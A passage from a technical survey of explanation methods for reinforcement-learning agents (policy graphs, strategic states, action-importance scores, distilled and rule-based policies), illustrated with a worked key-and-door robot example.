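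For policies with memory, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples histories by running the policy. It estimates, with a stated error and confidence rather than certainty, how often unwanted behaviour occurs over the memory states that the policy can reach. The estimate depends on how well the histories seen in training cover the possible ones, and on a learned classifier that predicts which memory states are feasible. The method doesn't produce explanations, but a test of a rule's precision over a run could use the same kind of sampling.

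The closest successor to the 2023 work on explanations appears to be Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026). It explains why an infinite run has some property, such as "user 2 never gets access", instead of why an agent took an exact series of actions. In one example, a system shares a resource between two users. After user 1's first request, it never grants access to user 2 again. Both users make a request at every step, but user 1's request at the first step is enough to explain why user 2 never gets access. User 1's request at the fifth step would not be enough, because user 2 could have had access before then.

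Some properties of infinite runs have no minimal explanation of this kind. For example, any infinite set of user 1's requests is a sufficient reason for why user 1 gets access infinitely often, but removing one request always leaves a smaller infinite set, which is also sufficient. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore allow conditions on the whole run, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests".

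They prove that every such property has a single weakest sufficient condition, made up of all the input sequences that produce the property. This condition is the same for every run with the property, so it is a global explanation of the system rather than a local explanation of one run.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also argue that the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations fails for reactive systems, but Bassan and colleagues rely on it. The conflict seems to concern infinite runs. For a run of fixed length, the hitting-set argument only requires that adding a condition never introduces an exception, which holds even when the altered runs must obey transition rules. An infinite run may have no minimal sufficient reasons from which to build contrastive explanations.

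Checking whether a set of events is a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. The prototype checked conditions on the whole run in about 0.4 seconds and constructed the weakest conditions in about 13 milliseconds. However, the systems were small hand-coded examples, and none contained a neural network.

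## Rules that refer to goals and later outcomes

The key robot's rule "no key, cell 3 or lower, therefore left" holds in every state the robot can reach, but it doesn't mention that the key lies to the left or that the robot needs the key to leave. If someone bricked up the door, the robot would still fetch the key and the rule would still have perfect precision, even though the trip would be pointless. The k-step explanations in the previous section cover more actions, but they also identify only what determines the actions, not what the actions achieve.

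Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that explaining one decision at a time doesn't give a human supervisor enough information to decide whether to trust an agent. The supervisor also needs to know what the agent is likely to do next.

### Graphs of what comes next

Topin and Veloso propose the abstracted policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The algorithm needs a deterministic policy, an estimate of each state's value (the total reward expected from that state onwards) and a set of recorded transitions, which developers often have from training.

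The algorithm discards any transition in which the policy would now act differently, and groups the remaining states by action. It then splits the groups using yes-or-no features. In a given group, let $p_1$ be the share of states in which a feature is true and $q_1$ the average value of those states, with $p_0$ and $q_0$ for the states in which it is false. The feature's importance is

$$|q_0-q_1|\sqrt{p_0p_1}.$$

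The algorithm repeatedly splits on the most important feature in any group until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen tolerance. It then counts how often the recorded transitions lead from each group to every other group.

For the key robot's seven-step run, suppose a state's value is minus the number of steps left. The algorithm starts with two groups: the two states in which the robot moves left and the five in which it moves right. In the second group, the average value is −2 in cells 3 to 5 and −4.5 in cells 1 and 2, so the feature "cell 3 or higher" has an importance of 2.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 1.2. With a tolerance of 1.5, the algorithm keeps both groups whole and returns this graph:

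| From | To "moves left" | To "moves right" | To the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| moves right | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The graph shows that the moves to the left come before a series of moves to the right that ends at the exit. But it gives the robot only a 1/2 chance of moving left at the second step, when it always does. This error occurs because the graph averages over the states in a group, regardless of how the robot got there. A lower tolerance would produce smaller groups and better predictions, but a longer explanation.

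Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing problem in which making one item may require others. With 15 items, the graphs identified which features mattered in a given state with over 93% accuracy using only 10% of the states, and with 98.7% accuracy using 80%. Predictions of later actions were consistently correct when transitions were deterministic, but became less accurate with each further step when transitions were random. The graphs also stayed small. As the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. They report no test with users.

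A group's features can't be read as an anchor, because the algorithm separates the actions before it considers any features. The recorded features only distinguish a group from others with the same action. In the key robot's graph, they don't include "no key", because neither group needed splitting. Splitting on one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. If a state's value is high when exactly one of two features is true, and all four combinations are equally common, each feature has an importance of zero.

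### Groups based on the agent's routes

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by the routes the agent takes instead of by its actions. The paper's example is a grid of four rooms connected by doors, with a goal in one corner. An agent may move up in some cells of every room, so the cells that share an action are scattered across the map and hard to describe. The paper's method recovers the four rooms almost exactly and marks the doors as intermediate goals.

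The method finds the most likely path between each pair of states under the policy by giving each transition a length of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the transition's probability, and finding the shortest path. It then clusters the states into groups, called meta-states, whose members are connected by likely paths. It selects a few strategic states in each group that lie on many of the paths out of the group, with a penalty for choosing states too close together. The goal is the only strategic state in its group.

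Suppose the key robot's two visited states without the key form one group, and its five states with the key form another. All five paths from cell 3 to the states with the key pass through cell 2, while no path from cell 2 passes back through cell 3. Cell 2 has a count of 5 and cell 3 has a count of 0, so cell 2 is the strategic state. The strategic state shows the user where the robot is heading, though a state can also lie on many paths only because there is no other route.

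For large problems, the method considers only states within a few moves of the current one, for example six moves in a game with a locked door. To test how much the result depended on the starting state, the researchers removed three pieces of food at random in a small version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state shifted by 0.63 cells on average.

Their user study also used this game. One policy had learned to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. In each question, participants saw either strategic states or rules from VIPER, a method that approximates a policy with a decision tree, and said which policy the explanation described or answered "unclear". The researchers displayed the VIPER rules on game boards to make them easier to read. Each person answered ten questions for each format. After removing five responses that looked like duplicates, the researchers had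 32, from people with technical backgrounds.

Participants identified the policy significantly more often with strategic states ($p=0.01$). They chose "unclear" for fewer than 5% of these explanations, compared with more than 25% of those from VIPER. They also rated strategic states higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

The task suited strategic states, since it asked about the agent's goal and offered only two possibilities. It didn't test whether people could predict the agent's next action, which is what a rule from a decision tree describes. If "unclear" counted as a wrong answer, some of the difference in accuracy may also come from people declining to guess.

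The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either format helped. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial designed to test whether explanations help people find the cause of an agent's mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recordings of an agent for particular behaviour. They specify how a video clip should start and end and what should happen in between, such as a car moving from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car. In one study, people without technical training learned to write such queries. In another, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a fixed summary of its behaviour. The clips show what the agent did, but users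 have to work out the rule behind them.

### Which actions mattered to an outcome

Another approach is to take something that has already happened and look for the agent's actions that helped bring it about. In *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023) let the user choose any condition $d$ that is true at the end of a run, such as "the robot has left". They call $d$ a predicate, though it can combine several conditions on the state.

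Let $P_k(d\mid s,a)$ be the probability that $d$ holds if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy for $k$ more steps. The importance of the action is

$$\text{imp}_k(s,a)=P_k(d\mid s,a)-\frac{1}{|A(s)|-1}\sum_{a'\ne a}P_k(d\mid s,a'),$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$. In other words, the score compares the chosen action with the average of the alternatives. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the action made the outcome more likely. The explanation shows the user the actions with the highest scores.

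For the key robot, let $d$ be "the robot has left through the door". Moving left and moving right are the only actions, and moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot where it is. The scores depend on the horizon $k$:

| Horizon $k$ | First move left | Second move left | Each move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a horizon of 5, the first move scores zero because the robot can't get out in time whatever it does. With a horizon of 7, only the first move has a nonzero score. Moving right instead would take the robot to cell 4, from which its policy would lead it to the locked door and keep it there. A wrong move at any later step would only delay its exit. A necessary step can therefore score zero. The robot must enter cell 1 to leave, but the move there from cell 2 scores zero because the policy would bring the robot back after a wrong move.

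These scores are hard to compute when the environment is random. In Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice, each action has three possible results, so 12 steps can unfold in up to $3^{12}$ = 531,441 ways. Saulières and colleagues proved that computing the score is #W[1]-hard when the horizon is the parameter, so probably no algorithm can avoid a steep rise in running time as the horizon grows, even if it handles large environments efficiently at short horizons. In their 2023 paper, they therefore approximate the scores by following only the most likely transitions.

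Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, avoid long horizons by working backwards. Their method computes exact scores for the last few steps of the run and selects the most important action. It then replaces the original outcome with a description of the state in which the agent took that action, and repeats the process on the steps before it. With four steps at a time, Frozen Lake has only $3^4$ = 81 possibilities to consider for each action.

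The paper illustrates this with Bob, who works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters his plants and reads. At the end of the day he isn't hungry. Eating mattered most in the last four steps, and Bob ate when he was hungry and had a full fridge. The method therefore looks for the earlier action that contributed most to that state and identifies shopping.

The intermediate descriptions resemble anchors. The method looks for a small set of features of the state $s$ such that at least a fraction $\delta$ of the states with the same values for those features have as good a chance of reaching the outcome as $s$. As in the probabilistic explanations discussed earlier, $\delta$ is a precision threshold, but here the rule predicts the chance of a later outcome instead of an action.

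By the paper's definition, a threshold of 0.8 means that 80% of the positions matching a description are at least as good as the original position. But in a Connect Four example, the paper interprets it as at least an 80% chance of winning from matching positions. If the original position led to a win 90% of the time, the definition would guarantee an average chance of winning of only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

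Each share in the examples was also estimated from only ten sampled states. With a threshold of 0.8, a description whose true share is 0.7 would pass about 38% of the time.

The backward method took 2 to 13 seconds for each of the paper's three examples, which were all runs of 12 actions. In the Connect Four example, three of the four actions it selected helped set up the winning diagonal. But the descriptions soon became too specific. The highest score was 0.726 for the original outcome, 0.113 for the first replacement and 0.003 for each of the next two. One replacement specified the entire board, which explains little about why the agent won. Computing the descriptions is also hard in the worst case, although counting matching states is less work than counting possible futures.

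*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) suggests that only a few of an agent's decisions improve on a simple default action, and ranks states by how much the decision there matters. The method treats the policy as a black box. *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay) instead describes three scenarios that show a likely, a good and a bad future from the current state. Finding the exact best and worst cases is hard, so the researchers train a second agent to control the environment and either help or obstruct the first.

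### Rules for the whole policy

A user who wants to know what an agent does in general may prefer one set of rules for the whole policy. Policy distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the agent across all the states it is likely to meet. LORE also trains a surrogate tree, but only a local one. An early example of policy distillation is VIPER (Bastani and colleagues, 2018). As Saulières and colleagues note, VIPER's decision trees are easier to check for safety and stability than the neural networks they imitate.

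*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* shows how such an approximation can fail. The researchers recorded 50 episodes of an agent playing a level of a Mario game. In each state, the rule learner could choose any action whose probability was at least 90% of the highest. It produced a list of ten rules, each of which applies only if no earlier rule does. One rule makes Mario move right when a red coin is in front of him, which earns a reward.

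The list was a readable summary of the agent's behaviour but scored poorly when used to control Mario. Seven of the ten rules had jumping as their action. Jumping was the best action most of the time, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level.

### Why accurate rules can play badly

A set of rules can match nearly all of an agent's recorded actions and still fail. Suppose the key robot's corridor is lengthened to 98 cells, with the key still in cell 1 and the door at the far end. The robot starts in cell 3, moves left twice and then right 98 times. The rule "always move right" matches 98 of these 100 actions, but a robot that follows it never gets the key, so it never leaves.

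The first mistake also takes the robot into states that the recording doesn't contain. All the recorded states beyond cell 3 include the key, so the 98% agreement provides no evidence about what the rule does there without the key.

Small error rates also add up over a run, as they did for step-by-step explanations. If a set of rules has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is only 37%. With 99% agreement, most runs can therefore fail if the agent can't recover from a mistake.

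Conversely, in the 3×3 grid described earlier, a robot that always moves right until it reaches the right column disagrees with the original policy in two cells but reaches the goal just as quickly. Agreement and reward therefore need separate tests.

The Mario researchers corrected their rules by running the original agent for another episode, collecting the states in which the rules did not match its actions, and adding conditions to the rules responsible. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules earned about as much as the original agent. But there were many more of them, and the only one shown in the paper has seven conditions. The original ten rules remain useful as an overview, but they do not play as well.

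This correction still used states visited by the original agent, which may not include the states an agent following the rules would reach after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's paper on imitation learning proposes a more direct remedy, which is to let a copy of the expert act, ask the expert what it would have done in the states the copy visits, and retrain the copy on the answers.

### Rules built from a chosen vocabulary

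Mario's rules refer to the contents of individual squares on the screen, but a rule can refer to a goal if someone supplies a condition such as "the key is to the left". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* does this with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The user first defines conditions that describe the environment and the available actions, and the program then looks for rules that fit the agent's recorded decisions.

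For the key robot, such a rule might be "move towards an object if you need it and don't have it". This rule would still apply if the key were in another cell, whereas a rule about cell numbers would not. However, the rule can only mention goals that the user has put in the vocabulary. An agent that always moves left for some other reason could also fit the rule whenever the key is on the left.

Besides the activation rate, the paper measures how much each feature contributes to the rules and how far two sets of rules differ in wording and meaning. These comparisons can reveal changes that the total reward doesn't show, such as an agent switching to a different strategy that earns the same reward. The paper tests the measures on a road junction, a shared warehouse and a game between opposing agents. The measures need no user study, so they are easier to repeat, but they don't show whether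 people understand the rules.

### Choosing a rule before acting

All the methods so far explain an agent that someone has already trained. Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, instead make a rule part of each decision. Their system allocates limited resources, such as heat warnings or wearable monitors for patients. At each step, it goes through the following process:

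1. A program describes the current state in words, and a language model writes several candidate rules.
2. A smaller neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, selects one of them.
3. The language model uses the selected rule to choose an action and write an explanation.

In one example, the city has four heat warnings left and the heat index is 107°F. A candidate rule is to issue a warning above 105°F if at least three warnings remain. The reason given is that spacing out the warnings helps keep them effective. Together, the rule and its reason address the original objection most directly, because the reader learns both when the system acts and what the action is supposed to achieve.

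Training rewards the network for good results in the environment and for rules that a language model rates as good explanations. Tec and colleagues report that the system was competitive with standard deep reinforcement learning and that survey participants found its explanations better, but they acknowledge that a language model's ratings can't fully replace human judgement.

Because the system selects the rule before it acts, the rule can influence the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But this doesn't make the rule an anchor, because the network might select a different rule and issue no warning on another day with three warnings left and a heat index of 107°F. Measuring the rule's precision would require running the whole system on other states that meet its conditions. The stated reason could also be wrong, since the language model wrote it without testing whether spacing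 out warnings has that effect.

### The guarantees these methods give up

Unlike an anchor, none of these explanations includes both a stated region and a minimum precision for the agent's action within that region.

| Explanation | What it adds to a rule on the current state | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| abstracted policy graph | which groups of states are likely to follow | whether a group's features determine the action, and how accurate predictions are several steps ahead |
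| strategic states | where the agent's likely routes lead | which action the agent takes in a given state |
| importance scores | whether an action made an outcome more likely | whether the same action matters in other states |
| distilled rules | an account of the whole policy | whether the rules are right about a particular state |
| rule selected before acting | a stated reason for the action | whether the same conditions would lead to the same action |

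Coverage also means something different here. A list of distilled rules that ends with a default gives an answer in every state, so its coverage is 1, but coverage does not measure how often the answer is right. An importance score applies only to one action in one run and does not define a wider region. The backward method's descriptions do define a region, but their threshold is on the probability of an outcome.

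A rule could include an outcome and keep an anchor's guarantee if its precision counted both the action and what follows. For an action $a$, an outcome $d$ and a horizon of $k$ steps, this would be

$$P\left(\pi(s')=a\ \text{ and }\ d\text{ holds within }k\text{ steps}\right),\qquad s'\sim D(s|A).$$

For the key robot, the rule could be "no key, cell 3 or lower, therefore left, and the robot has the key within two steps". Over the nine reachable states, this rule has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 2/9. If the outcome were "the robot leaves within seven steps", the precision would also be 1, but it would fall to 0 if someone blocked the door. Testing such a rule requires a simulator, as does measuring precision over a run.
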